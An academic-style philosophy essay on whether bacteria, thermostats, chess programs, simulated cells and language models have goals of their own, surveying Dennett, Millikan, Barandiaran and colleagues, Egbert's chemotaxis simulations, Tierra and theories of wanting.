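Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for over 400 years. You could install it somewhere safe, but it could not move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and escape from danger.

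You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have the same idea, and your robot will then have to compete, bargain or form alliances with theirs. It will work out subsidiary goals from its overall task of keeping you alive. Some of these may keep it busy for a century, and some may be bad ideas. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission and serve a different one.

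If artefacts have only their makers' goals, then this robot merely seems to plan and decide, even when it is working against the person who built it. Dennett then pointed out that humans are in the same position as the robot. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines that genes help to build, and that can respond quickly to danger when genes cannot. If the robot's goals are derived because it exists to preserve the sleeper, then the goals of humans and *E. coli* are derived too, because natural selection shaped both to preserve their genes.

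Dennett accepted this conclusion and denied that it was a problem. People really do want things, so a goal can be both derived and real. He also accepted that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. But it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, so hearts exist for a reason even though nobody had it in mind. Dennett inferred that there is no deeper fact about what an organism's states mean than the best interpretation of what they are for. If two interpretations are equally good, as they might be for a coin detector newly arrived in Panama, no further fact determines which is right.

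His opponents objected in different ways, but their arguments give little support to the idea that a bacterium has goals of its own. Searle's view depends partly on the conviction that we know from the inside what we mean. Even if that shows humans have goals of their own, nobody supposes that *E. coli* knows from the inside what it is looking for.

Dretske, who tied agency to learning, told Dennett in a letter that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when new. He thought that after a robot had spent days or years learning from its surroundings, some of its states might mean something independently of what its engineers intended. On this view, a reinforcement learner has a stronger claim to original intentionality than *E. coli*, because it has learned and the bacterium has not, whereas the designer argument implies the opposite.

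Dennett answered with the example of the cuckoo chick, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest soon after it hatches. The chick has learned nothing and presumably has no idea why it does this, but the purpose of the behaviour is clearly to get rid of its rivals for food. Dennett argued that if trial and error within one life can give an internal state a meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well. Fodor raised the further difficulty that there is no clear moment when an animal stops learning what a state means and starts using it.

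### Natural selection as a designer

One objection to Dennett is that natural selection has no intentions. A thermostat's goal is derived from somebody's earlier wish for a warm room. Nothing wanted *E. coli* to find sugar, and genes do not want to survive, so the bacterium's goal cannot be derived from anyone's wishes. Dennett anticipated this objection and replied that if every purpose came from an earlier one, the chain would never end, and that it is better for it to end in a mindless process than in an unexplained mind.

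That explains where goals come from better than it explains whose they are. A thermostat's owner has a better claim to its goal than the thermostat does, whereas nobody has a competing claim to the bacterium's goal, unless we take talk of selfish genes literally. So being built by someone does differ from evolving, and Dennett's comparison does not remove that difference. But a system can have no rival for a goal and still not own it, as the example of the river shows.

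Ruth Millikan, a philosopher whom Dennett counted as an ally, thinks selection gives organisms purposes in a stronger sense than he allowed. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) argues that the history of selection largely settles what a trait is for, even when little evidence of that history survives. She also argues that the intentional stance, Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as rational, works only because of such a history. Suppose a few ink marks on paper match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give you reason to expect more only if selection or learning shaped the animal to act sensibly.

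If Millikan is right, the second premise of the designer argument is mistaken, because anything that has a purpose gets it from a history of design. She does not conclude that every product of selection is rational. Tortoises and alligators, for example, have lasted a very long time with a few simple tricks. Hearts also have purposes in her sense, so something more must explain why a purpose belongs to a whole organism.

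Dennett's comparison also assumes that natural selection explains why an organism has its goals, as a programmer's design explains a program's. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, points out that philosophers of biology dispute this. Suppose a female has a useful new mutation and passes it on to her daughter, while her brother lacks it and dies young. According to Elliott Sober, the daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, not because her uncle died. On his view, selection only eliminates individuals, so it explains only why the trait is common, as Dretske held about the scarlet gilia. Karen Neander replies that when small changes build up over many generations, earlier rounds of selection help explain what later individuals are like.

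Even if Sober's view is correct, it would not help the designer argument much. Programmers sometimes breed programs by making random changes to many copies and deleting those that do worst. By Sober's reasoning, the deletions would not explain why any surviving program behaves as it does, so its goals would not derive from the programmer's choices either. Nanay also notes that a goal is not derived just because something external partly explains it. That must be correct, because children can have ambitions of their own even though outside influences partly explain them.

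### Making a goal one's own

A woman whose parents pushed her into medicine may come to care about her patients as much as any other doctor does, and it would be silly to say that curing them is really her parents' goal. A goal's origin therefore does not determine who owns it now, and the second premise is false as it stands. For the same reason, the bacterium has no advantage over a designed system, since lacking a designer is not enough to give it goals of its own.

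The goal may be hers because she could give it up. She weighs it against other things she cares about, and she might stop if she came to think that medicine did more harm than good. This is more than keeping a goal after its source has gone. Suppose the sleeper in Dennett's story dies in 2200 and the robot goes on guarding the capsule. The goal has outlived the person who set it, but a lamp on a timer will also come on every evening after its owner has died. The robot has a better claim than the lamp to a goal of its own only if it could discover that the sleeper was dead and either find something else to do or have some reason to carry on.

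If a goal is a system's own only when the system can reconsider it, then people easily qualify as having their own goals. Natural selection presumably shaped sexual desire because it leads to children, yet couples use contraception. Dennett said that people can learn to ignore the interests of their genes. *E. coli* can't learn to do this. By this test, Dennett's imaginary robot has goals of its own, but the bacterium and the payroll program don't.

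### Control from inside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea propose a standard that doesn't depend on designers or on reconsidering anything. They begin with goal-directed behaviour, which they think always involves a larger thing, called a field, guiding a smaller thing within it. A dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung moves away from the pile and gets back on course whenever something diverts it. The pattern of polarised light in the sky guides it. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could not find their way. By this definition, even a rock falling down a well is very slightly goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom.

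Babcock and McShea hold that a guided system is an agent only to the extent that what guides it lies inside it. For example, two swimmers might be moving away from a beach in the same direction, one carried out to sea by a rip current and the other swimming away from some noisy children. The second swimmer is guided mainly by a state of her own brain, her wish for peace and quiet, which controls the parts of her brain that move her arms and legs.

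They do not require behaviour to be free of prior causes. They say one thing controls another when changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second. If the world is deterministic, someone who throws a pair of dice may determine how they land, but does not control the result.

Agency then becomes a matter of degree. A rock has almost none. A bacterium has some, because structures inside it control its flagella. A dung beetle has more, because it has more nested levels of control and many systems working in parallel, such as those for steering round obstacles and finding mates. A digger wasp would presumably rank with the beetle. Babcock and McShea also accept that some non-living things have a little agency, such as a hurricane, in which the large rotating mass of air directs the formation of the eye.

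They conclude that *E. coli* has more agency when there is no food gradient to follow. In their view, a gradient takes away some of the cell's control over where it goes, as laws restrict a citizen, while a bacterium in a uniform solution is fully in charge of itself, though it will eventually starve. But their own example of the dice counts against this. Without a gradient, the cell tumbles at random, so it has no more control over where it ends up than a thrower has over how dice land. In a gradient, changes in its receptors reliably alter how long it runs, so the cell has more control over where it goes even though the environment also influences it more.

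It is also unclear how to apply the standard to software. A large accounting package contains routines that call other routines, many levels deep. If each level counted, the package might have more agency than a bacterium. Babcock and McShea could answer that their levels are physical structures, one inside another, and that routines are not physically nested. But then a program's score would depend on how engineers laid out the computer's chips, which seems irrelevant to whether the program acts for itself. Still, they are right that what matters is who controls a system now, and a maker who can no longer reach a machine no longer controls it, whatever he intended.

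### Three difficult cases

These arguments use "own" in different senses. In the designer argument, a goal is a system's own only if nobody else gave it to the system. Dennett argued that this sense is useless because it would imply that people have no goals of their own either. Nicholson means a goal that serves the system itself when pursued, and Soto and Sonnenschein combine this sense with the one in the designer argument. Babcock and McShea require only control from inside the system. The example of the doctor depends on being able to reconsider a goal. The table applies each sense to a program whose owner has gone, a program that rewrites its own targets, and a strain of *E. coli* that engineers have altered to make fuel.

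| What makes a goal the system's own | Abandoned program | Program that rewrites its targets | Engineered *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else gave it the goal | No | No, if someone wrote the rules for rewriting | Yes for finding food, no for making fuel |
| Pursuing the goal serves the system | No | Not usually | Yes for finding food, no for making fuel |
| Control comes from inside | To some extent | To a greater extent | To a large extent |
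| It can reconsider the goal | No | Within limits | No |

The abandoned program might be the disk monitor, still deleting temporary files on a company's server after the company has closed. Its work used to help the company and now helps no one, but that does not mean the monitor has begun to work for itself. If the staff used to adjust its settings, it does now have slightly more control.

Whether a program that rewrites its own targets is more independent depends largely on how it chooses them. A heating controller might lower its set point whenever electricity became expensive, because its owner had told it to keep the monthly bill under £100. It would be changing one derived goal to serve another. If it picked new targets at random instead, nobody would have given it those targets, so the fourth premise of the designer argument would make them its own. That is absurd, because picking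 a goal at random doesn't make it the controller's own any more than obeying an instruction does.

It is fairer to require that a system be able to correct some of its goals in light of others, as it learns what pursuing them leads to, than to require that it choose every standard by which it revises them. People cannot choose all their standards either. They reconsider their ambitions in light of other things they care about, many of which they got from their upbringing. Some programs could meet the fairer requirement to a modest extent, but a bacterium probably could not.

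When Jain asked whether *E. coli* engineered to make fuel had become a machine, Nicholson said that it still works primarily for itself, because it goes on making everything it needs to stay alive. He added that people can exploit organisms only if they respect their need to survive. This is a little too strong, since biologists can also build bacteria that destroy themselves on command, but the general point is sound. Making fuel uses up energy and materials, so a mutant cell that stops making it may well grow faster than its neighbours, whereas a payroll program would gain nothing by losing the ability to print payslips.

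If engineers built a cell identical, molecule for molecule, to a natural *E. coli*, the designer argument would imply that the natural cell acts for itself and the built one does not. Requiring agents to descend from earlier organisms would have an even odder result, because the built cell would not count as an agent but its daughters, perhaps twenty minutes later, would. Nicholson would treat the two cells alike, which is surely right, since they would respond to food in the same way and have just as much to lose. So if a bacterium has goals of its own, it has them because of what it does to stay alive, whether or not anyone designed it.

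## Must an agent keep itself in existence?

A thermostat is not harmed if it lets the room freeze, but an *E. coli* that keeps failing to find food eventually dies. One influential account holds that this is why the bacterium has goals of its own and the thermostat does not. A norm is a standard by which what a system does can succeed or fail, and on this account a norm is the system's own if the system must meet it to continue existing.

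The idea that an agent must keep itself in existence owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in the 1960s about metabolism, the chemistry by which an organism takes in matter and energy and rebuilds itself. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an organism constantly loses material and must replace it to survive, which it can fail to do. Jonas concluded that "to be" is the built-in goal of metabolism. He also thought that an organism's identity is its own, whereas an artefact's identity comes from people. A clock counts as one thing rather than a collection of cogs because people have a use for it.

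The biologist Stuart Kauffman reached a similar view by thinking about energy. In *Investigations* (2000), he described an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. In a steam engine's work cycle, steam expands and pushes a piston, and the engine then returns to its starting position. The cylinder makes this possible by keeping the steam from spreading out in every direction. The engine did not build its cylinder, but a cell uses energy from food to build the membranes and enzymes that channel that energy, so some of its work makes further work possible.

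Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the most precise version of the account in *Defining Agency* (2009). They compared earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, and found a shared idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They drew three conditions for agency from this description.

### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

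An agent must first be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container does not do this, because the container determines where the gas ends. An observer can call a table, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only the observer's convenience unites them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that not all individuals can arise this way, because each observer would then need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on forever. Abel and colleagues treat the boundary as something a system does not choose for itself. A cell is a good counterexample, because it builds its own membrane.

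An agent must also be the source of what passes between it and its surroundings, a condition called interactional asymmetry. Water may enter a cell by osmosis because dissolved substances are more concentrated inside than outside. This may benefit the cell, but the cell isn't doing anything. Similarly, when a mother cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the kitten's temperature returns to the range it needs, but the mother is the one acting.

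The third condition, normativity, is that the system regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts inside a person's body and moves her hand, so it meets the first two conditions. But it doesn't meet the third, because it isn't aimed at anything and can't go wrong the way reaching for a cup can. A planet's motion doesn't meet it either, because a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

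The verdicts of Barandiaran and colleagues on five cases show why they think all three conditions are necessary:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
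| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism influences its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict is about one interaction. The same kitten would be an agent when it crawled towards its mother.

### The diver on the cliff

Asymmetry is the hardest of the three conditions to define. A gliding bird is a counterexample to the idea, based on Kauffman, that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. The wind carries the bird while it steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding to a perch is surely an action. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) compares the energy needed to persuade people with the energy needed to push them. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule, yet it can set millions of people travelling to another country, while pushing them there would take at least a billion joules.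 This difference is real, but a small signal can also release a lot of energy in a machine. The weak current through a thermostat's contact can control a heater thousands of times more powerful.

Barandiaran and colleagues object to the alternative of measuring statistically whether a system influences its surroundings more than they influence it. They compare a person who dives off a cliff with one who falls. Gravity and air dominate both descents except for a split second at the start, so such measurements would hardly distinguish them.

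They therefore look for asymmetry in how a system changes the conditions of an interaction. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its surroundings. Leaving out some of their notation, they write

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S), at certain times only.

The first line means that how the system changes depends on its own state and the state of its surroundings. The second line means the same for the surroundings, so the first two lines treat the system and its surroundings symmetrically. F and G also depend on background conditions, and p stands for those the system can alter. The third line introduces an asymmetry by making changes in p depend on the system's state.

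In a simplified version of the cliff example, p is 1 while someone's feet are on the rock and 0 once they have left it. If we ignore the air, the person's downward acceleration in metres per second squared is

9.8 × (1 − p).

The value of p is 0 on the rock and 9.8 afterwards for both the diver and the faller. The two cases differ in what changed p, which was the diver's leg muscles in one and a crumbling ledge in the other. The same leg movement in the middle of a field would have produced only a small hop, so what an agent does depends on where it is as well as on how it moves. An agent also need not be altering p all the time, which fits Frankfurt's example of the driver who coasts downhill without touching the controls.

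A muscle spasm at the edge of the cliff would also change p from inside the body, which is one reason asymmetry isn't enough without normativity. A thermostat passes the asymmetry test too, since its state determines whether the heater is connected.

Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this part of their account is incomplete. The person building the model can often choose whether to treat something as a background condition or as part of the state. Treating contact with the rock as one more fact about S and E, for example, would remove the third equation. The equations clearly express the difference between diving and falling, but they don't provide an independent way to find it.

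### The definition, clause by clause

In their final definition, a system is an agent in a particular interaction with its environment if and only if it meets two requirements. The first is that it is an open autonomous system, which has three parts:

- It is a network of processes. Each depends on at least one other process in the network and makes at least one other possible, and each would tend to run down or stop if isolated from the rest.
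- Its environment consists of the processes outside the network that can affect it and that it affects.
- It depends on certain conditions, which its own organisation determines and which in turn depend on the environment.

The second requirement is that it modulates the interaction adaptively, which has two parts:

- It alters the constraints on how it and the environment affect each other.
- The alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

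The first requirement defines the individual, because everything in the network of mutual dependence is part of the system. It also sets the norms, because some conditions keep the network going and others destroy it. The second requirement is that the system itself produces changes that serve those norms.

The pilot light in many older gas heaters comes close to meeting the first requirement. Its flame warms a metal junction, which generates a current that holds open the valve supplying the flame with gas. The flame and the flow of gas therefore depend on each other. The metal parts survive if the flame goes out, but the definition concerns processes, not parts. The pilot light clearly fails the second requirement, because it does nothing to protect itself from a draught. If an engineer used the current to raise a shield whenever the flame began to flicker, the heater could reasonably be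 called a very simple agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues also hold that regulation must involve the system as a whole. A part that regulates everything else by a fixed rule, regardless of the system's state, would act on the system like something outside it. Their view is almost the reverse of Buehler's conjecture that an individual guides a process when a central coordinating structure controls it. The two views may be compatible if the central structure responds to the state of the whole system, as a brain responds to hunger.

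### Does *E. coli* qualify?

*E. coli* easily meets the first requirement. Its metabolism produces the enzymes that drive it and the membrane that keeps them together, and none of these would last long without the others. Sugar is good for the cell and some other chemicals are poisons because of how the cell works, not because anyone decided it.

The second requirement is harder. In the table of cases, metabolism influences how the bacterium swims, but Adler's experiments showed that much of *E. coli*'s swimming is not influenced in this way. Metabolism built the receptors and motors, but the receptors control the motors from moment to moment, whether or not the cell is getting food.

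Read literally, the definition counts swimming towards galactose as agency, because it helps to maintain a normal cell, but excludes swimming towards fucose, which the cell cannot use. This is strange, because the same kind of machinery is at work in both cases. Counting swimming as agency if it usually helps could avoid this result, but what usually helps depends on the surroundings in which the machinery evolved, and the account was supposed to base a system's norms on its present organisation. The requirement that the whole system take part would tend to exclude receptor-guided swimming altogether. Barandiaran and colleagues list as unsolved the related question of how to treat useful behaviour, such as a reflex, whose mechanism operates independently of the rest of the organism.

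However, *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviewed evidence that metabolism does influence how some bacteria swim. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores chemicals that resemble its attractants but which it cannot use. If experimenters stop it from using one attractant, it no longer responds to that one but still responds to the others. Even *E. coli* has to use oxygen chemically to swim towards it. A later team also saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those that had not attracted it in Adler's experiments.

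### A simulated cell without sensors

Egbert and colleagues then asked how little a cell needs for its metabolism to guide it. They simulated bacteria with no receptors and no signalling pathway. Inside each one, a catalyst uses one kind of food for material and another for energy to make more of itself, along with some waste. The catalyst constantly breaks down, so it nearly disappears if the food runs out.

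The only link between chemistry and movement is that the chance of tumbling at each step is proportional to the amount of catalyst. If a starving cell tumbles once in a hundred steps on average, a well-fed cell with twenty times as much catalyst will tumble once in five. The well-fed cell's runs are so much shorter that the starving cell will typically travel about five times as far in the same time. Hungry cells therefore wander until they happen upon food, while well-fed ones stay roughly where they are. This differs from the better-known behaviour of *E. coli*, which climbs a gradient by comparing current conditions with recent ones.

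The team placed 100 of these cells in an evenly spaced grid across a square and let them move. In the first experiment, both kinds of food were most concentrated at one point, and the cells gathered there. In the second, the team also spread an alternative food evenly over the square. The cells could now live anywhere, and they mostly stayed where they were.

The third experiment had different foods in two corners, and cells gathered in both. The team then added a chemical that destroyed one ingredient of the first food before the cells could use it. The cells left that corner and kept gathering in the other. In the fourth experiment, food was everywhere, and the team introduced a poison that interfered with metabolism. The cells had no way to detect the poison, but it slowed their metabolism, which made them run, and they moved away from where it was strongest.

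In the fifth experiment, cells could use a food on the right only after picking up a missing ingredient from a strip on the left. The food attracted only cells that had passed through the strip. In the last experiment, the concentrations of the two ingredients rose in different directions, with a poison between them. The cells gathered where the combination best supported their metabolism, rather than where either ingredient was most concentrated.

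Such a cell would ignore fucose, since fucose would not feed it. It could also respond suitably to a chemical that none of its ancestors had met. Egbert and colleagues give the example of two substances that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A cell with receptors would need to evolve special machinery to handle them, whereas their model cell would stay where its metabolism ran well.

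These results are limited evidence about real bacteria. Egbert and colleagues present the model only as a proof of concept, and they chose its chemical constants by hand to produce the effects that interested them. The simulated cells use no energy to move and never deplete the food around them. Some evidence suggests that *E. coli* could work in a similar way. Fumarate, a product of its metabolism, acts directly on the motors and makes tumbling more likely, and cells without most of the usual signalling pathway can still perform a kind of chemotaxis. But when the model was published, no one had tested whether fumarate guides the cells towards food in this way.

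Metabolic guidance isn't always better. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) simulated simple versions of two strategies, responding only to the surroundings and responding only to metabolism, and found that each fails to keep a cell alive in some situations. Cells using the first can ignore their own needs, while cells using the second can't react until their metabolism changes. He showed that a simple switch between the two can combine them effectively.

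*E. coli* therefore clearly counts as an agent when its energy supply affects how it swims, and less clearly when only its receptors control its swimming. Excluding receptor-controlled swimming completely would be too strict, since someone who puts sweetener in her coffee is also acting, even though the sweetener gives her little or no energy. *Paramecium* also maintains itself, and the way it backs away from obstacles raises the same question of whether a reflex can count as agency.

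### Programs that keep themselves going

The payroll program, the thermostat and the hand-written chess program fail the first requirement, because how well they do their jobs does not affect whether they continue to exist. A program that learns by reinforcement also fails, because its reward is a number that does nothing to maintain it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function to maximise.

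A program does not maintain itself just because it will be deleted if it performs badly. If engineers deleted every learner that scored below 100, each learner's existence would depend on its score, but the engineers would still do all the maintaining. A low score would not cause anything in the program to break down, as a lack of sugar does in a bacterium.

Barandiaran and colleagues nevertheless hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so some program might be an agent. One candidate is a pair of programs on a server, each of which restarts the other if it crashes. They are hard to stop, because an operator has to shut them both down at once. But neither needs the other to keep running, since a program that is working normally carries on until something interrupts it. They would depend on each other if the computer were so unreliable that each program crashed every few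 seconds. They would then lack only the second requirement, which a programmer could partly meet by having them move to another computer whenever theirs became overloaded. Even so, each restart would use a file on disk that neither program had made or could repair.

A computer virus reproduces without maintaining itself. It copies itself into other programs or onto other machines, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. This looks like regulation that serves the virus, but each copy sits on a disk unchanged until somebody deletes it, and its instructions don't produce or repair one another. Self-maintenance doesn't require reproduction either, since a mule usually cannot reproduce but maintains itself for decades.

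Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built a more lifelike system called Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first one, which was 80 instructions long. Random changes altered the programs, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed some of them, generally starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. Other programs then evolved resistance to them.

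Nobody designed the parasites in Tierra, so they are a good example of software whose goals, if it has any, did not come from a programmer. As a population, they survive only by copying themselves. But although the programs in Tierra evolve, they do not maintain themselves. An individual program does not repair the damage that random changes do to it, and it doesn't have to act to keep itself from decaying. Ray's system also determined which stretch of memory belonged to which program.

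The strongest candidates are patterns of behaviour rather than programs. Researchers have simulated a robot whose controller makes any combination of sensing and moving easier to repeat each time it occurs. Patterns that the robot stops repeating fade. If turning towards a light changes what the robot sees so that it turns again, the pattern keeps itself going, much as a habit does. Each part of the pattern leads to the next, and some patterns can adjust to changes in the surroundings in ways that help them last. The possible agent is the habit, not the robot or the code. It seems to meet both requirements, unless maintaining oneself inside a simulation doesn't count.

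### Why algorithms might only imitate agents

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms manufacture themselves and so set their own goals, whereas an algorithm does not spend energy to persist, and people can store, erase and reload it indefinitely without affecting its performance. He accepts that a program could imitate self-manufacture, but argues that a computer separates its software from its hardware, whereas a cell's genes specify the enzymes that read and copy them. He adds that an algorithm deals only with problems that someone has already defined, while an organism has to find out what matters in a world far larger than it can grasp.

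The point about storage is weaker than it sounds, because microbiologists keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and then revive it. A frozen cell does nothing, but the fact that it can be frozen doesn't show that it was never an agent. Jaeger's point about hardware is better. The two programs that restart each other do nothing to maintain the chips they run on, whereas a bacterium makes nearly all of its own machinery. But this is a fact about existing computers, and it would not apply to a robot that built and repaired its own hardware.

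*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to language models. It concludes that a model lacks individuality, because its own activity does not produce or even directly affect it, and lacks normativity, because it does not generate its own norms or goals. A model also partly fails the condition of asymmetry, since it responds to a prompt and does not sustain the interaction by itself. The paper calls it an interlocutor automaton, or a "library-that-talks". Engineers can reduce the failure of asymmetry by letting a model run for longer, with tools and a stored memory, but that would not give it individuality or normativity.

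### Actions that do nothing for survival

Many actions, such as diving off a cliff, don't help to keep anyone alive. The digger wasp is an even more awkward case for the view that agency requires self-maintenance. She feeds herself on nectar and hunts crickets for her young, so her hunting uses up energy and does nothing to maintain her. On this view, hunting, the behaviour she is famous for, is not an action.

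One reply, suggested by Jaeger, is that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so to benefit their offspring, relatives or others of their kind. This explains why wasps hunt, but not how hunting meets the definition, which requires an action to maintain some of the processes that make up the system itself. If descendants count as part of the system, then the agent is the lineage rather than the wasp.

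Barandiaran and colleagues reply instead that norms need not come from metabolism, because habits and other patterns of behaviour can also sustain themselves. A diver may be maintaining her identity as someone who dives. A wasp's nervous system may have an organisation of its own, which her hunting helps to keep stable. They add that an action need not respond to a direct threat, since a tension or imbalance can be enough.

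This reply works well for routines, but less well for a person who gives up smoking. Smoking is a strongly self-sustaining habit, yet giving it up is clearly an action. A defender could say that the person quitting is protecting her health, or her picture of herself as someone with willpower. But if theorists can always find some pattern that an action maintains, the account no longer excludes anything, as happened with the lectern that supposedly wanted to stay where it was. To avoid this, they would have to identify the pattern beforehand and show that it would weaken if the agent stopped acting on it. That might be feasible for a simulated robot, but it is much harder for a wasp.

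### An agent that could not die

Suppose a fox's body became indestructible and no longer needed food, but she otherwise stayed the same. She would still go out at night, go round fences and chase voles, because she enjoys it. She would still seem to be acting. Many religions also describe gods who act but cannot die, and these descriptions are not contradictory, whether or not such gods exist.

Jonas might answer that nothing would matter to a fox whose body needed no upkeep, because nothing could go well or badly for her. But she could be bored or frustrated, and she could fail to catch a vole. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that her habits would still need upkeep. That may be true, but it would be incidental to her agency, because she still seems to be an agent if we also imagine that her habits never fade.

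Moss raises a related worry in a 2024 review of essays on agency in nature. A theorist who assumes that agency distinguishes organisms, and then finds that agency depends on something only organisms have, may have argued in a circle. Barandiaran and colleagues partly avoid this, because their definition does not mention life and they allow for agents that are not alive. But they tested their conditions against intuitions about familiar cases, all but one of them living, and the conditions conflict with intuition in the case of the immortal fox.

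The objection refutes the claim that every agent must maintain itself, but not the claim that self-maintenance is one way for a system to have norms of its own. The second claim matters more for *E. coli*, because a bacterium cannot reconsider its goals and probably doesn't enjoy anything. Dennett's survival robot may be the opposite case, since it could reconsider its mission even if its engineers had made it almost unbreakable.

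### Can a simulation really be in danger?

When a simulated bacterium starves, a programmer's rule reduces a number in the computer's memory. No chemical breaks down, and the electronics work equally well whether the number is large or small. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and one might similarly think a simulated struggle to survive puts nothing at risk.

However, some things are just as real in a computer as anywhere else. A simulated calculator really adds. When the reaper removes a program from Tierra, that copy is really gone, and a habit that fades from a simulated robot no longer affects what the robot does. Whether a simulated system can really maintain itself therefore depends on whether self-maintenance is more like being wet or more like adding. Jaeger treats it as the physical achievement of using energy to hold off one's own decay. Barandiaran and colleagues define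 it by how processes depend on one another, and they allow those processes to be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Their definition gives no obvious reason to exclude processes in a computer.

The habit maintains itself in the sense that the definition requires if it would disappear without its own activity and adjusts that activity to prevent this. A critic could object that the habit is in danger only because somebody wrote the rule that makes it fade. This objection is inconsistent with the earlier conclusion that a cell built from scratch would act for itself just as a natural one does, because who made a system vulnerable should matter no more than who made the system.

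Anyone who accepts the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues should therefore count a habit in a toy robot as a minimal agent, and probably the gas heater with the shield as well. Someone who finds that absurd can follow Jaeger and require a system to build its own physical parts, which excludes both but still includes *E. coli*. But that person then needs to explain why building physical parts matters, since self-maintenance was relevant to agency because it let a system succeed or fail by its own standard.

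## Does wanting require a mind, and does moral standing depend on it?

Even if *E. coli* has a goal of its own because it has to find food to survive, it sounds odd to say that the bacterium wants food, although we readily say this of a fox. Philosophers have given three main accounts of what a want is, which differ on how much wanting something adds to having it as a goal.

### What a want adds to a goal

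On the simplest account, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about, so a want is hardly more than a goal. The thermostat then wants the room to be at 20 degrees, the chess program wants to win, and *E. coli* wants more of whatever its receptors bind.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. He is disposed to turn radios on, but it would be strange to say that he wants them on. People also want things they can't affect, such as for a friend's operation yesterday to have gone well.

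On another account, wants and beliefs work together to produce action. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A fox who wants voles goes to the field if she thinks they are there, and to the hedge if she thinks they have moved. The same belief can also lead to different actions, depending on what she wants. If she believes there is a dog in the farmyard, she will stay away when she wants to rest, but may go there when she wants to lure the dog away from her cubs.

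A thermostat has a minimal version of this arrangement. The dial sets the target temperature and the metal strip responds to the actual temperature, so turning the dial changes what the heater does without changing the strip. But the dial and the strip can combine in only one way, and neither has anything else to combine with.

When *E. coli* follows a chemical, no separate part of the cell holds a target. Phosphate builds up on the protein CheY when conditions get worse, and the same phosphate makes the cell tumble. Ruth Millikan calls states that describe and direct at the same time "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books.

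The chess program does much better than either, because its record of the board is separate from its scoring formula. If a programmer reverses the formula, the program will use the same record to try to lose. It has only one want and has beliefs about only one subject, but this makes its wants narrow rather than absent. Donald Davidson would have objected that it has no beliefs at all, since he thought only creatures with a language could have them. His standard seems too high, because it would mean that foxes have no beliefs either.

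The remaining account ties wanting to reward or to pleasure. Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), argued that to want something is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward, meaning that it drives a certain kind of learning. The thermostat and the hand-written chess program do not learn, and nobody has shown that a single *E. coli* does. A program that learns by reinforcement comes closer to wanting in Schroeder's sense.

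Others say that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased at the prospect of getting it and displeased at the prospect of not getting it. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and unable to act, yet hope for sunshine and are disappointed when it rains. If they want sunshine, wanting does not require a disposition to act.

Experiments on rats suggest that pursuing something and enjoying it depend on partly different systems in the brain. Kent Berridge and his colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from the parts of rats' brains involved in reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as other rats do.

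| What a want is | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Hand-written chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to bring something about | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state that combines with beliefs | Barely | No | Yes, within chess |
| A state that makes something a reward | No | No, unless single cells can learn | No |
| A disposition to feel pleased or displeased | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

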